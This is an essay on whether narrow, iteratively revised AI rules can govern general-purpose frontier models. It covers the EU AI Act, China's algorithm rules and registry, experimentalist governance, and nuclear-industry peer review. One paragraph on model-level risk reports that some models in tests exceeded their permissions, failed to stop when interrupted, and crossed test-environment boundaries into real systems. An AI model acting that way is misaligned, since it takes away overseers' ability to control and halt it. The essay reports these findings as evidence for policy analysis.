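# Can Iterative, Application-Specific Regulation Handle the Risks of General-Purpose Frontier AI?

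## Rules for uses, rules for models, and rules built to be revised

A general-purpose AI model is software that can do many tasks and that companies build into many products. One such model may draft letters, write computer code, rank job applicants and answer questions about a rash. Models at or near the limit of current capability are called frontier models. Governments began to write binding rules for AI in the early 2020s and have taken two main approaches. Some regulators, China's above all, write a narrow rule for one use of AI at a time, then revise it or add another as they learn. Other governments have written or proposed general rules for the most capable models. The strictest proposal would require developers to get a licence before training or releasing such a model.

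Application-specific regulation is attractive because officials can study the application they regulate. With delivery apps, for example, they can find out how the apps work, who gets hurt and what the companies could do differently. But a general-purpose model has no single use, and the company that trains it cannot list everything other companies will build with it.

### From the developer to the user

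Lawmakers can regulate AI models or the systems built from them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), written by more than 100 independent experts, uses GPT-5 to explain the difference. GPT-5, which OpenAI released in 2025, is a model that processes text, images and audio. ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat window, web access and other software to make a working product.

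Developers first gather text and images from across the internet and clean them, and they can remove dangerous material at this stage. In pre-training, tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months, adjusting the model's internal numbers, called weights, until it has learned the patterns in the data. In post-training, developers correct and reward the model's answers until it behaves more as they want. The resources for a leading system cost hundreds of millions of dollars, so a rule that applies at training covers few companies.

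Such a rule can restrict the data, or it can use the amount of computation as a trigger. The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, does the latter by placing extra duties on developers whose models took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations to train. Teichmann (2026) points out in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act* that the developer is the party that knows whether it has crossed that line. Distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one, weakens this point of control because it is inexpensive. Some researchers have tuned highly capable models this way with as few as 1,000 examples.

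The next stage is release. A developer can keep the weights private and let other companies' software call the model over the internet, or it can publish them for anyone to download, run and alter (open weights). Many duties in the AI Act begin when a model is first available on the EU market. The European Commission's *Article 3* page defines the provider as whoever puts the model on that market under its own name, even if someone else developed it. Providers must keep technical documentation for the Commission's AI Office and give information to the firms that build on the model, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*.

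Using release to trigger regulation has drawbacks. Once a developer releases a model's weights openly, nobody can recall the copies, and users can remove the safeguards more easily. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model also excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. A rule that depends on release may therefore start too late to address problems inside the laboratory.

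Suppose a software firm builds GPT-5 into a tool for screening job applicants. Rules can also apply to this product. The Act calls the firm a downstream provider and classes such hiring tools as high-risk. Once the duties for high-risk systems take effect (the EU postponed them in July 2026), the firm will have to manage the tool's risks, document how it works and design it so that a person can oversee it. To do this properly, the firm needs enough information about the model from OpenAI. Sometimes another company trains the model further before the firm uses it, for example on legal or medical texts. Lawyers have argued over when that company becomes the provider of a new model. According to *General-purpose AI models*, a briefing by the law firm CMS, guidance that the Commission issued in July 2025 treats only some such companies as providers of new models.

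The last place is use, where the employer that runs the screening tool is the deployer. The job applicant may be affected by the result without ever using the software. The employer's duties will include human oversight, staff training, monitoring, keeping the automatic logs for at least six months, and suspending the tool if it poses a risk. Someone who asks ChatGPT for help with a cover letter at home is a user but has no deployer's duties, since the Act exempts personal, non-professional activity.

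One company can fill several of these roles, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. With open weights, unrelated parties may fill each one. Teichmann argues for dividing the duties partly by who controls what. The developer decides how to train and test the model, while only the deployer can make sure that a person reads the application before a rejection goes out. Regulators can change the model at the beginning of the chain, where they have to guess at much of the harm, but they have little power to change it near the end, where they can see who gets hurt and how.

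### One use or many

How much a rule covers is a separate choice from what it attaches to, and *Lessons From the World's Two Experiments in AI Governance* (O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan, 2023) treats it as the first question for any legislature. An application-specific rule, which the paper calls vertical, covers one use or type of AI, while a horizontal rule applies across many uses.

China's 2021 rule on recommendation algorithms protects delivery drivers from excessive workloads, and its 2022 rule on synthetic media addresses the consent of people whose faces or voices are altered. Neither provision would make sense in the other rule. The AI Act instead sorts applications into four risk tiers, from minimal to unacceptable, with predefined duties or bans, and regulators can assign a new application to an existing tier.

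A horizontal law need not regulate models. Early drafts of the AI Act were horizontal but dealt only with end uses. *Comparative Global AI Regulation* (Chun, Schroeder de Witt and Elkins, 2024) recounts how the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 caught European policymakers off guard. The final law then added a separate track for general-purpose models. The term "application" can also be broad. *China's AI Regulations and How They Get Made* (Sheehan, 2023) notes that China's rule on recommendation algorithms covers both social media feeds and the software that sets expected waiting times for food deliveries.

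China, the EU and the United States all combine broad and narrow approaches. China's rules are narrow, but they share an algorithm registry, where developers of different products file information about their training data and their own security assessments. The EU has one broad law but leaves standards bodies to specify what it requires of particular systems. The United States has had non-binding federal guidance for all sectors and binding local bans on single uses.

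O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan concluded that neither approach can stand alone, because a purely horizontal law cannot be specific enough for every application and many unconnected narrow rules are hard to comply with. Europe and China still lean in opposite directions. In November 2026, *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026*, a report by Chinese and foreign experts for the Beijing-based World Internet Conference, contrasted Europe's comprehensive law with China's targeted measures. By then, those measures extended to human-like companions and to agents (AI systems that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision).

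### Built to change, or built to stay

Iterative regulation means issuing a limited rule early, then revising it or adding to it as experience comes in. Sheehan lists this separately from the use of narrow rules, though China has combined the two so regularly that they can look like one policy. When Chinese officials find a rule flawed or too limited, they issue a new one that fills the gap or widens the scope. In April 2023, for example, they judged the rule on synthetic media insufficient for chatbots and published a draft on generative AI, less than five months after finishing the earlier text. This approach confuses companies, but the officials regard that as acceptable.

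The case for revising rules applies to broad rules as well as narrow ones. Urs Gasser argued in *Governing AI With Intelligence* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2024) that there is little evidence about which interventions produce which results, so rules should be easy to update and, when they no longer fit, to revoke. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this predicament an "evidence dilemma" because governments that act early may do something useless or harmful, while waiting for proof leaves people exposed. Political scientists had already developed a fuller theory, experimentalist regulation, which combines provisional common goals, local freedom in how to meet them, reporting with peer review, and periodic revision.

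So a narrow rule can be iterative or fixed, and so can a horizontal one. Real rules come close to all four combinations.

| | Iterative | Fixed |
|---|---|---|
| **Application-specific** | China's 2022 rule on synthetic media, with a draft on generative AI following in 2023 | Bans on facial recognition in some US cities |
| **Horizontal** | The EU AI Act's criteria for the riskiest general-purpose models | The EU AI Act's start dates for high-risk duties, as amended in 2026 |

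Because a legislature can amend almost any law, the right-hand column depends on whether the people who wrote the rule planned for change. A ban on facial recognition, for example, prohibits one use outright, and a city council that changes its mind must amend or repeal the ban.

The AI Act appears twice because its parts differ. Chun and colleagues call it adaptive legislation, in which lawmakers deliberately left technical criteria for the riskiest models open to later adjustment. The threshold of 10²⁵ operations is a good candidate for revision because it was reportedly a compromise between camps that wanted 10²⁴ and 10²⁶.

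Lawmakers chose certainty when they set the start dates for high-risk duties. The Commission had proposed in November 2025 to link the start to readiness, but the final text of July 2026 has fixed delays instead, as the law firm A&O Shearman explains in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Postponing the original dates took new legislation, which was the first substantive amendment to the Act, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan had warned in 2023 that a static horizontal law was unlikely to hold up in such a fast-changing field, and that legislatures choosing this route would need the ability to amend it.

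### Three kinds of risk

Most published lists sort AI risks by their source or by the type of damage. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups them into malicious use, malfunctions and systemic risks. China's AI Safety Governance Framework, a non-binding guide from the standards committee TC260, originally divided risks into those inherent in the technology and those arising from its application; version 2.0 added "derivative" risks to society at large, according to SESEC's *TC260 Published AI Safety Governance Framework 2.0*. For choosing between narrow and general rules, it is more useful to sort risks by where a regulator would have to look to notice them.

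Some harms are confined to one use of an algorithm. For example, a delivery company's algorithm may allow too little time for each trip, so couriers ride dangerously to keep up. Chinese academics and journalists documented the plight of food delivery workers, which led to the worker protections in the 2021 rule. A regulator who knows the delivery business can see this harm, find the companies responsible and check whether the remedy worked.

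Cross-use risk becomes visible only when someone looks at a model's many uses together. Suppose a popular open-weight model has a security flaw, and a hospital, a bank and a school all run assistants built on it. Each sector's regulator may see a modest fault in one product, but none of them can see that a single attack would work on all three. In *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, Sheehan and Singer (2025) describe how TC260's experts similarly warn in the framework that defects in open base models could spread as users adapt and deploy them.

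Dependence on a shared supplier can have the same effect even when the model has no flaw. The World Internet Conference cites a 2025 finding by the Financial Stability Board, an international body that monitors the financial system, that generative AI depends on a few suppliers of chips, cloud services and pretrained models. An outage at one supplier could therefore hit many financial institutions at once. A financial regulator might well spot that danger within its own sector, but it would not see the risk to hospitals that use the same supplier.

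Model-level risk comes from what a model can do or tends to do, whatever product it is in. The clearest example is helping someone make a weapon. In 2025 several developers released new models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological or chemical weapons. Someone looking for that help might try a homework tutor, a coding assistant or the model itself, so a rule about tutoring apps is poorly suited to this risk.

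A model may also act against its operators' instructions. The World Internet Conference reports that some models, when tested in simulated operating systems and databases, exceeded their permissions or failed to stop when a human interrupted them. It also reports that frontier models have crossed the intended boundaries of a test environment and affected real systems. A rule written for consumer products would not apply to a test environment.

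These kinds of risk overlap. A scam with a cloned voice is a harm within one use, but it relies on a capability of the model. "Systemic risk" is an especially ambiguous term. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses it for the effects of widespread deployment across society, which is close to cross-use risk, while the AI Act uses it for a risk specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models, which is closer to model-level risk.

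Iterative regulation depends on experience, which is plentiful for some risks and scarce for others. The World Internet Conference counts many incidents of fraud and cyberattack but finds that the evidence on catastrophic risks, such as loss of control over highly autonomous systems, comes mainly from capability tests and expert judgement. It also finds that fewer than 30 per cent of the 24 countries it assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Regulators could learn from tests instead of accidents, but they would need access to the models, or to developers' results, before public release.

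Can regulators who start with narrow rules and keep revising them control cross-use and model-level risks in time? "In time" means before a flaw in a shared model has spread through many products, or before anyone has used a model's help with a weapon.

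## Experimentalist regulation before AI, 1998 to 2020

The theory of rules designed to be revised came out of American law schools in the 1990s and drew its early examples from nuclear reactors, police beats and child-protection offices. *A Constitution of Democratic Experimentalism* (Dorf and Sabel, 1998) begins by arguing that the United States was too varied and changeable for Congress or federal agencies to write precise rules that would settle most future cases. It adds that when they wrote in general terms instead, interest groups interpreted the rules to suit themselves.

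Michael Dorf and Charles Sabel of Columbia University proposed a different division of labour. Local bodies would be free to try their own solutions. In exchange, they would have to share their results with others facing similar problems, and a national agency would use the best results to set standards for everyone. Dorf and Sabel took much of this from private firms, which had learned to compare their methods with other companies' methods and to trace each defect to its cause.

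Freedom to experiment achieved little without a system for sharing results. In the 1990s the US Environmental Protection Agency ran a pilot project called XL, which waived permit requirements for companies that promised to do better than the rules demanded. The agency had no system for comparing the trials and drawing standards from them, and Dorf and Sabel blamed this for many more of the negotiations failing than succeeding. A second programme, the Toxics Release Inventory, shared information but set no limits on pollution. Factories had to report how much they released of some 650 chemicals, and the agency published the figures. Journalists and local activists ranked the polluters, investors marked down the shares of companies that ranked badly, and reported releases fell substantially in most categories. Since the agency did little to check the reports, some managers may have improved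 their rank by understating their releases.

Sabel and the political scientist Jonathan Zeitlin then applied the idea to Europe. *Learning from Difference* (Sabel and Zeitlin, 2007), a working paper published as a journal article in 2008, found the same pattern in the European Union's rules on telecommunications, electricity, medicines, food safety and a dozen other subjects, and called it experimentalist governance.

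### The four steps

Central and local bodies, together with outside groups with a stake in the matter, first agree on a broad goal and a way to measure progress towards it. They accept the goal provisionally, without fully defining it. Examples are "good" water and a single European electricity grid.

Local bodies then pursue the goal as they see fit. In the EU these are usually national ministries or regulators, but they can also be companies. They try several different approaches to the same problem, which they could not do under a uniform rule.

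In return for this freedom, each body must report its results regularly and submit to peer review, in which people who do the same job elsewhere compare the results and ask for reasons. They might ask, for example, why one country monitored its rivers monthly when its neighbour found that too infrequent. The comparison produces evidence about which methods work and where. It also shows opposition parties and campaigners at home what alternatives their government could have tried.

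Finally, the bodies that set the goals use the review to revise the goals, the measures and the decision-making procedures. They may also bring in people whose views turned out to be indispensable. The cycle then repeats. Sabel and Zeitlin (2011), in *Experimentalism in Transnational Governance*, claimed three advantages for this arrangement: it leaves room for local differences, it helps people learn from those differences, and it lets them correct in one round the mistakes they made in the last.

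A government can revise its rules often and still skip most of these steps. Officials who publish a rule, watch what happens and amend it have carried out only the last one. They have seen the results of only the method they chose, and nobody with comparable experience has made them explain why they chose it.

Peer review also has to do a job that legislatures normally do. Sabel and Zeitlin argue that a parliament cannot hold an agency to account by giving it instructions and later checking whether it obeyed if the parliament cannot describe success in advance. They build on a 2003 study by Nicolaides and colleagues of how EU countries carry out common policies. That study allowed that a national agency that departs from its instructions may discover something the legislators prefer to their original plan. Punishing every departure would lose these discoveries. Instead, the agency has to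 explain its decision, show that it considered the effects on others, and face judicial challenge and preferably peer review. Peers are preferred because only they know enough to tell a good explanation from an excuse.

### Uncertainty, divided power and a rule everyone dreads

Sabel and Zeitlin set two conditions and called them "quite minimal". One is strategic uncertainty, which means that policymakers recognise that they do not know how to achieve their own goals. If they did know, they could order everyone to use the right method and save the cost of the trials. The other is that no single actor has the power to impose a solution without taking the others into account. An actor with that much power has little reason to listen. (China's local policy trials, in which the central government picks the results it wants to spread, fit the first condition better than the second.)

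Their reply to critics, *Experimentalism in the EU* (2012), stated the uncertainty condition more precisely. It argued that experimentalist arrangements spread as the problem facing governments and regulated parties shifts from ignorance to uncertainty. An ignorant regulator can ask an expert, but under uncertainty no one has the answer yet, and people find out what works only by trying.

The 2011 paper acknowledges that divided power can prevent agreement. A large group with very different views may never agree on a first goal, and one strong member may block every proposal even though it cannot push through its own. A company or ministry could also take part in the peer review without taking it seriously, and submit figures that overstate its performance. Sabel and Zeitlin concede that peer review alone can be ineffective for this reason, and their main remedy is the penalty default.

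The idea comes from contract law, where courts apply a default rule when a contract doesn't address some point. In 1989 Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner showed that a default most people would not have chosen can be better than one they would, because it can give the person who has important information a reason to disclose it. Suppose a factory owner orders a machine part and will lose a fortune if it arrives late, but the seller doesn't know this. If the law makes sellers pay only for losses they could have foreseen, the owner has a strong reason to mention the danger before signing, and the two can then agree on a price for the risk.

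A court or agency can hold a harsh rule in reserve and apply it if the parties fail to work out a better one. This threat can work even if nobody thinks the harsh rule is good. One example is the European electricity forum in Florence, which began in 1998. It met twice a year, bringing together national regulators, ministries, grid operators, traders and consumer groups to settle how a European power market should run. When talks stalled, the European Commission periodically threatened to use its powers under competition law. Competition law deals with cases one at a time and after the fact, so it was a poor tool for designing rules such as the charges for sending electricity across a border. But companies and governments feared an unpredictable outcome imposed on them more than a compromise, and the threat proved especially effective in the talks on those charges.

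### How nuclear operators came to inspect one another

On 28 March 1979 part of a reactor core melted at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania. The presidential commission that investigated said the industry should set and police its own standards of excellence, alongside strict government rules. That December the companies that ran America's reactors founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They had a selfish reason to care about each other's safety, since another accident at the worst plant could end the nuclear business for all of them.

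*Changing Business as Usual*, a chapter in the 2011 report of the US commission on the Deepwater Horizon oil spill, gives the best description of how INPO works. It examined INPO as a possible model for oil drilling. At that time 26 companies ran 104 reactors on 66 sites, and INPO inspected every site once every two years. Each inspection team had about 20 members. A third were permanent INPO staff, a third were on loan from the industry for 18 to 24 months, and the rest were employees of other companies who came for that one inspection. They spent two weeks studying data from the plant, two weeks on site and up to two more on the report. INPO discouraged box-ticking and did not write its reports as checklists. Inspectors watched people work, and according to Dorf and Sabel they kept asking why things had gone wrong.

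Each site then received a grade from 1, the best, to 5. A 5 meant a shutdown, and INPO had not given a 5 since the late 1980s. About 40 per cent of sites got a 1, and 10 to 15 per cent got a 3 or a 4. Every year, INPO's president gathered the companies' chief executives in a private room and read out the grade of every site. The chief executive responsible for a 4 had to explain it on the spot. The other executives understood reactors, knew one another and had money at stake in each other's performance, so a weak excuse was unlikely to persuade them. At the dinner for all the conference guests, INPO named only the sites with a 1.

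Insurance added a financial penalty for poor grades. The operators insured their plants through a company they jointly owned, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which saw the grades and charged less for well-rated sites. It also required them to stay in INPO or prove that they had equally good oversight elsewhere, which no operator had ever tried to do. Members have since told INPO to make copies of its evaluation reports available to the insurer, according to INPO's January 2025 account in the NRC's *Tenth National Report for the Convention on Nuclear Safety* (2026).

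The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), the federal agency that licenses reactors, backed INPO's oversight with its legal powers. GAO's *Nuclear Regulation* (1991), a review by the audit office of the US Congress, found that INPO had no legal authority over the companies and that the industry had not created it to replace the NRC. INPO could suspend an uncooperative member, but only the government could order a plant to close. If INPO finds that a company has broken federal rules and has not reported it, INPO must make sure the NRC hears of it.

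The Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania showed how private pressure and public power could combine. From December 1984, INPO's inspectors reported serious safety problems there, including workers asleep on the job, but the owner, Philadelphia Electric, did too little. INPO sent more inspectors and a series of letters, and its concerns eventually prompted the NRC to shut the plant. When the company submitted a plan for restarting, INPO convened a panel of other operators, which condemned it. Several top executives lost their jobs in 1988. Until then, INPO's authority had been in some doubt. According to an industry presentation published by CSIS, a Washington think tank, some members challenged that authority in INPO's first five years, and a review by senior executives responded by strengthening it. The companies were revising the procedure as well as the standards, as the fourth step requires.

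Safety improved greatly in the following years. Dorf and Sabel report that emergency reactor shutdowns, known as scrams, fell by 80 per cent per reactor between 1980 and 1990. Safety system activations fell by 60 per cent between 1985 and 1990. Claims Journal's *Nuclear Safety Model May Prove Useful for Oil Industry* (2010) reported that US reactors ran about 60 per cent of the time a year after Three Mile Island and over 90 per cent in the late 2000s. This helps to explain why the companies kept paying for INPO, since reactors earn more when they run more of the time.

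It is harder to say how much of the improvement INPO caused. Every company licensed to run a US reactor has belonged to it continuously, so there are no non-members to compare them with, and the NRC, the insurers and the companies' own engineers were all working on safety in the same years. The Deepwater Horizon commission credited INPO only in part. The gains also take continued effort to maintain. In its 2025 account, INPO describes a rise in scrams in late 2023 and early 2024, after two years of record lows, and admits that the industry is struggling to halve serious events from their 2021 level.

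Critics complained most persistently about secrecy. In 1992 a federal appeals court held that INPO's reports were exempt from the Freedom of Information Act. James Ellis, a former head of INPO, says confidentiality helps the system hold operators accountable, on the theory that employees speak frankly when their words stay private. Critics also thought the NRC was handing its job to the companies. *Who the Hell is Regulating Who?* (1996), by the Washington watchdog group POGO, took its title from an NRC official's 1987 complaint that the agency had given in to the industry. The Union of Concerned Scientists has questioned whether an inspector paid by the operators can be impartial.

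Dorf and Sabel thought the complaint was too narrow, because INPO's findings did reach the NRC, the companies and state utility commissions. They still considered the secrecy excessive, and cited the Toxics Release Inventory as proof that the public can make good use of alarming facts. The Deepwater Horizon commission later described more limited sharing, in which INPO revealed its assessments only to chief executives and site managers, discussed trends with the NRC four times a year, and notified the agency of serious problems at particular plants. If that description is right, the public had to trust INPO to decide which problems were serious.

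### Defining clean water while cleaning it

European countries had to compare rivers and lakes that differed far more than reactors do. Since the 1970s the EU had regulated water through seven detailed laws on subjects such as dangerous substances and water for fish. In 2000, after years of negotiation, the Water Framework Directive replaced them with one broad obligation for member states to achieve "good" water status by 2015 and manage each river basin as a whole. Good status covered the life in the water as well as its chemistry. A healthy mountain stream and a healthy coastal lagoon contain different plants and fish, and the law left the methods and values for judging them to be worked out during implementation.

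The officials applying the directive soon found they needed somewhere to do this. In May 2001 the heads of the national water departments, known as the Water Directors, agreed with the Commission on a Common Implementation Strategy, which the directive does not mention. Technical working groups compared what countries were doing and drafted guidance, for example on how to measure water quality and where to set the threshold for "good". A coordination group chaired by the Commission reviewed their work, and the Water Directors met twice a year to steer the process.

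The guidance was not binding and was expected to be updated over time. Member states could measure their rivers in their own way, but they had to send the Commission regular reports on their monitoring programmes and their plans for each river basin. The Commission then published scoreboards comparing their results, using benchmarks the working groups had devised.

Sabel and Zeitlin, drawing on research by Joanne Scott and Jane Holder, focus on how the process then developed. Every two years the participants reviewed their own organisation, merging some activities and creating new groups to draft guidance. Similar expert groups, which included industry and environmental organisations, helped to prepare further laws on matters such as groundwater. In some cases, including the rules for national reporting, the Commission and the member states turned voluntary guidance into binding law. One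 country's practice could therefore become a recommendation after comparison with others, and later a legal requirement for all member states.

This is good evidence that officials from very different countries can build and maintain a system for revising rules, but not that the rivers got cleaner. Sabel and Zeitlin describe the EU's institutions as their designers meant them to work, and acknowledge that the available evidence did not allow a comprehensive assessment of the institutions' effects.

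### What the critics said

In 2012 the journal *Regulation & Governance* published a set of articles on Sabel and Zeitlin's work, which Eckert and Boerzel (2012) introduced in *Experimentalist governance*. Boerzel (2012), in *Experimentalist governance in the EU: The emperor's new clothes?*, asked what the concept added to a field that already had network governance, cooperative governance and several other kinds. Verdun (2012), in *Experimentalist governance in the European Union*, found the theory most helpful where EU institutions lack clear powers and member states will not accept a single policy. On this view, experimentalism may have less to offer where an authority can impose a policy.

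Others worried about accountability to voters. Peer review makes experts answer to other experts, and most citizens have never heard of the Water Directors. Fossum (2012), in *Reflections on experimentalist governance*, called the theory useful for describing policymaking in complicated political systems, but argued that nobody could judge its contribution to democracy without paying more attention to elected representatives. Sabel and Zeitlin argue in *Learning from Difference* that when every government must publicly defend its choices against those of its neighbours, voters and campaigners learn about options that officials might have preferred to keep quiet. They concede that whether anyone uses this information depends on domestic politics. Their argument applies much better to the water directive, which has published scoreboards, than to INPO.

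A more damaging criticism was that companies and national regulators negotiate because a higher authority can step in if they fail. Scholars such as Adrienne Héritier and Burkard Eberlein described forums like the one in Florence as bargaining in this "shadow of hierarchy". If they are right, the learning depends on ordinary state power, and experimentalism is a cleverer way of using that power.

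Sabel and Zeitlin replied that the critics had misunderstood the threat. In a true shadow of hierarchy, the authority could write an almost acceptable rule by itself, and the parties, who know more, help make it much better. In Florence, they argued, the Commission could not have written such a rule, and the parties cooperated because its intervention would have been bad for everyone. The distinction is real, but the critics' practical point still holds. Whether the fallback rule is decent or terrible, some public body must have the legal power to impose it and must appear willing to do so. Peach Bottom fits the critics' description fairly well, since the NRC could and did close the plant.

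Experiments can also favour the people who design them. *Experimentation* (2018), a chapter in a book on climate policy, traces how this happened with the Clean Development Mechanism, which let rich countries meet their climate commitments by paying for emissions cuts elsewhere. The idea was controversial when it appeared in the late 1980s. Some people wanted it to transfer technology to poor countries, others worried about justice between North and South, and industry wanted cheap reductions. Supporters including Norway, the Netherlands and the World Bank went ahead with trials, starting with forest planting in Guatemala. The teams running the trials developed ways to calculate how much carbon each dollar saved, but learned little about the other aims. When governments adopted the mechanism in 2001, it largely reflected the interests of private investors, because a decade of projects had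 produced methods and experts only for that version. In the Netherlands, officials and large companies similarly captured a programme of experiments meant to make energy and farming sustainable.

The theory does offer a response to this. Periodic revision covers the goals and membership as well as the methods, so people who were left out can be brought in later. In *Experimentalist governance*, Sabel and Zeitlin (2012) also address differences in power and argue that experimentalist reforms can overcome such barriers in their own way. But in the climate case, a late revision would have had to undo working contracts and an established profession. The choice of what to measure in the first round therefore deserves as much suspicion as a final rule.

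The hardest objection to answer is that there is little proof this learning improves results. Scholars disagree even about how well the procedures work. Sabel and Zeitlin cite the EU's 1985 directive on environmental impact assessment as a case where officials repaired a blocked system of revision. Andrea Lenschow judged the same directive to be among the worst-implemented pieces of European environmental law, while Scott and Holder think such verdicts overlook its indirect effects on decisions. A decade after the symposium, Zeitlin and Rangoni (2022), in *EU Regulation Between Uniformity, Differentiation, and Experimentalism*, compared electricity with banking to see how far, and under what conditions, experimentalism is efficient and legitimate. They gave a conditional answer, limited to fields where countries depend heavily on one another and uncertainty is high.

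### Learning from accidents that did not happen

These cases suggest that the method works only when people can detect failures. An official can sample a polluted river, and a reactor's records show an emergency shutdown even if no one outside the plant notices.

The failures also have to be comparable. American reactors used a small number of known designs at a limited number of fixed sites, so a report of a faulty valve at one plant was useful to many others. The Deepwater Horizon commission doubted that INPO's model would transfer unchanged to offshore oil because drilling companies kept moving to new places and introducing new equipment, which they were reluctant to show to competitors.

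People also have to survive failures to learn from them. If a country picks a poor way to monitor its lakes, it can choose a better one in the next round. But no sensible regulator would let 26 companies try 26 approaches to reactor safety and wait for meltdowns to show which ones failed.

INPO got around this by treating small events as evidence about large ones. Operators reported disruptions at their plants to a shared system, and INPO's staff separated harmless interruptions from those that could have led to something worse. They worked out what had caused each dangerous event and how to prevent it, and sent the analysis to every operator. Inspectors later visited each plant to check whether the operator had acted on the warnings. The industry could therefore learn from many near misses in the years between serious accidents.

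The method depends on knowing which small events are related to the disaster. Nuclear engineers understood fairly well how a stuck valve or a failed pump could lead, step by step, to a damaged core. For frontier AI models, regulators would need to identify events that happen often enough to be counted and that come about in the same way as the catastrophe they fear.

BP's record shows how badly a company can go wrong by tracking the wrong safety indicators. The company reported in 2009 that its injury rates and spills had fallen by about 75 per cent since 1999. During those years an explosion at its Texas City refinery killed 15 workers, and one of its pipelines leaked more than 200,000 gallons of oil onto the Alaskan tundra. In 2010 the Deepwater Horizon rig exploded while drilling a BP well, killing 11 men. Injury rates are a poor measure of the risk of a refinery explosion, but investigators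 of the Texas City explosion found that BP's managers had measured and rewarded personal safety, such as avoiding slips and sprains, and had neglected the condition of the equipment.

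## China regulates one application at a time, 2021 and 2022

China's first target was the use of algorithms to choose news stories, a problem officials could see on their own phones. In 2016 the country's most popular news app was Toutiao, which used an algorithm to pick stories for each reader. Its owner was ByteDance, which later created TikTok. That December ByteDance's founder, Zhang Yiming, told a business magazine that Toutiao did not need an editor-in-chief and should not try to teach its users values. The Communist Party had always been able to hold some person responsible for featuring a story, but Toutiao had handed that decision to software. Later that month the party's main newspaper, the *People's Daily*, replied that editors-in-chief were even more necessary in an age of algorithms.

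In April 2018 the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, ordered app stores to block downloads of Toutiao for three weeks, and Zhang apologised in public. Sheehan (2024), in *Tracing the Roots of China's AI Regulations*, traces China's first binding rule on algorithms to this dispute. That rule covers recommendation algorithms and took effect in March 2022. A rule on "deep synthesis", the use of AI to create or alter text, images, sound and video, came out in November 2022 and took effect in January 2023.

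### Feeds, prices and delivery times

The recommendation rule applies to companies that use certain algorithms to provide information to internet users in mainland China. DigiChina's *Internet Information Service Algorithmic Recommendation Management Provisions* (2022) lists algorithms that generate, personalise or rank content, filter searches, or dispatch work and make decisions, but does not contain the term "artificial intelligence".

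Most of the duties concern what people see. Companies must promote "mainstream value orientations" and be able to adjust front pages and lists of trending searches by hand. When they find illegal material they must stop it spreading, keep a record and report it. Users also gained the right to switch off personalised recommendations, to delete the tags an app uses to profile them, and to get an explanation from a company if its algorithm has a major effect on their interests.

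Other duties each make sense for only one kind of product. Online shops may not use customers' habits to charge them unreasonably different prices. Companies that assign work by algorithm must protect workers' pay and rest, and must improve the software that sets hours, orders and rewards.

The CAC coordinates enforcement, which it shares with the industry ministry, the police ministry and the market regulator. The penalties are small and uneven. A company that offers no off switch, or fails to complete a required registration of its algorithm, first gets a warning and a deadline. If it refuses to comply or the case is serious, officials can suspend its information updates and fine it between 10,000 and 100,000 yuan, at most about $16,000 at the time. The duties on workers, prices and mainstream values carry no fine of their own, so officials have to rely on other laws to punish a breach.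 Even the maximum fine means little to ByteDance, and the CAC had already shown in 2018 that it could punish the company far more severely without this rule.

The protection for delivery workers goes back to September 2020, when the magazine *Renwu* published a long investigation into the work of China's roughly 6 million food delivery riders. Two companies, Meituan and Ele.me, controlled 98 per cent of the market, and their algorithms set routes, delivery times and pay. As the companies competed, they cut both the times and the pay. The article described riders running red lights and dying on the road. It drew on years of surveys by Chinese labour sociologists.

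In response to intense public anger, Ele.me let customers choose to wait five more minutes, and Meituan added eight minutes of "flexible" time. Many commentators dismissed this as shifting the burden to customers. In July 2021 seven government agencies told the platforms to use a "moderate algorithm" instead of the strictest one. A month later the CAC included worker protections in its draft rule, and advisers to the drafters told Sheehan that the *Renwu* article was the reason.

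The wording was vague, but the companies reacted. An engineering manager at one platform told Sheehan in July 2022 that changing the delivery algorithm had become a top priority. Meituan claims that its software now makes four delivery-time estimates and uses the longest. These are the companies' own accounts, and Sheehan cites anecdotal evidence that the work was still gruelling and precarious. Comparing the number of injured riders before and after the change would be a better test.

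### The algorithm registry

The recommendation rule also created a registry. Companies must file any algorithm with "public opinion properties" or "social mobilisation capabilities", but the rule defines neither phrase. Many companies were unsure what the phrases covered, and the first filings included search filters and an app that recommends parenting tips.

The company has ten working days after it starts the service to submit its name, the type of algorithm, where it is used and a self-assessment. If the documents are complete, the CAC or its local office must issue a filing number within 30 working days, and the company must display the number on its website or app. As written, the rules have officials check for missing documents after a product launches and give them no power to approve it beforehand.

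In August 2022 the CAC published the first 30 filings, which included algorithms from Tencent, Alibaba and ByteDance. Most were a single page. The social media company Weibo wrote that it calculates its list of trending searches by adding three kinds of popularity and multiplying the sum by a rate of interaction. In *What China's Algorithm Registry Reveals about AI Governance*, Sheehan and Du (2022) remark that someone who had never seen the algorithm could have guessed this.

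The CAC collects much more than it publishes. Screenshots of the online forms in its user manual show that companies must enter the name and source of every dataset used in training and state whether the algorithm takes in biometric or other personal information. Sheehan and Du found no sign that the government gets the code. Officials also may not have been able to do much with the information they did get. At one meeting with the CAC, ByteDance's staff had to use metaphors and simplified language to explain how their algorithms worked.

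The idea for the registry may have had two sources. The Chinese legal scholar Liu Deliang called for one in 2016, after a student died following bogus medical treatment he had found through an advertisement on the search engine Baidu. Later, an expert whom the CAC consulted pointed to New York City's directory of algorithms. That directory covers software used by city agencies and so helps residents watch their government, whereas China's registry covers companies' software and mainly helps the government watch the companies.

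O'Shaughnessy and Sheehan describe the registry as a horizontal tool inside a vertical system, because rules with different duties all use the same database. The CAC built the registry once and could then attach it to each new rule, asking for extra details where an application required them. Without shared tools, each department that regulates AI has to start from scratch.

A single database might also help officials notice cross-use risks, such as many products depending on one flawed model. But officials would have to search for such connections, because the CAC organised the registry by algorithm, and some companies had to make more than five filings for one app. An assistant that only a bank's employees use would probably be missing from the registry, because filing depends on influence over the public.

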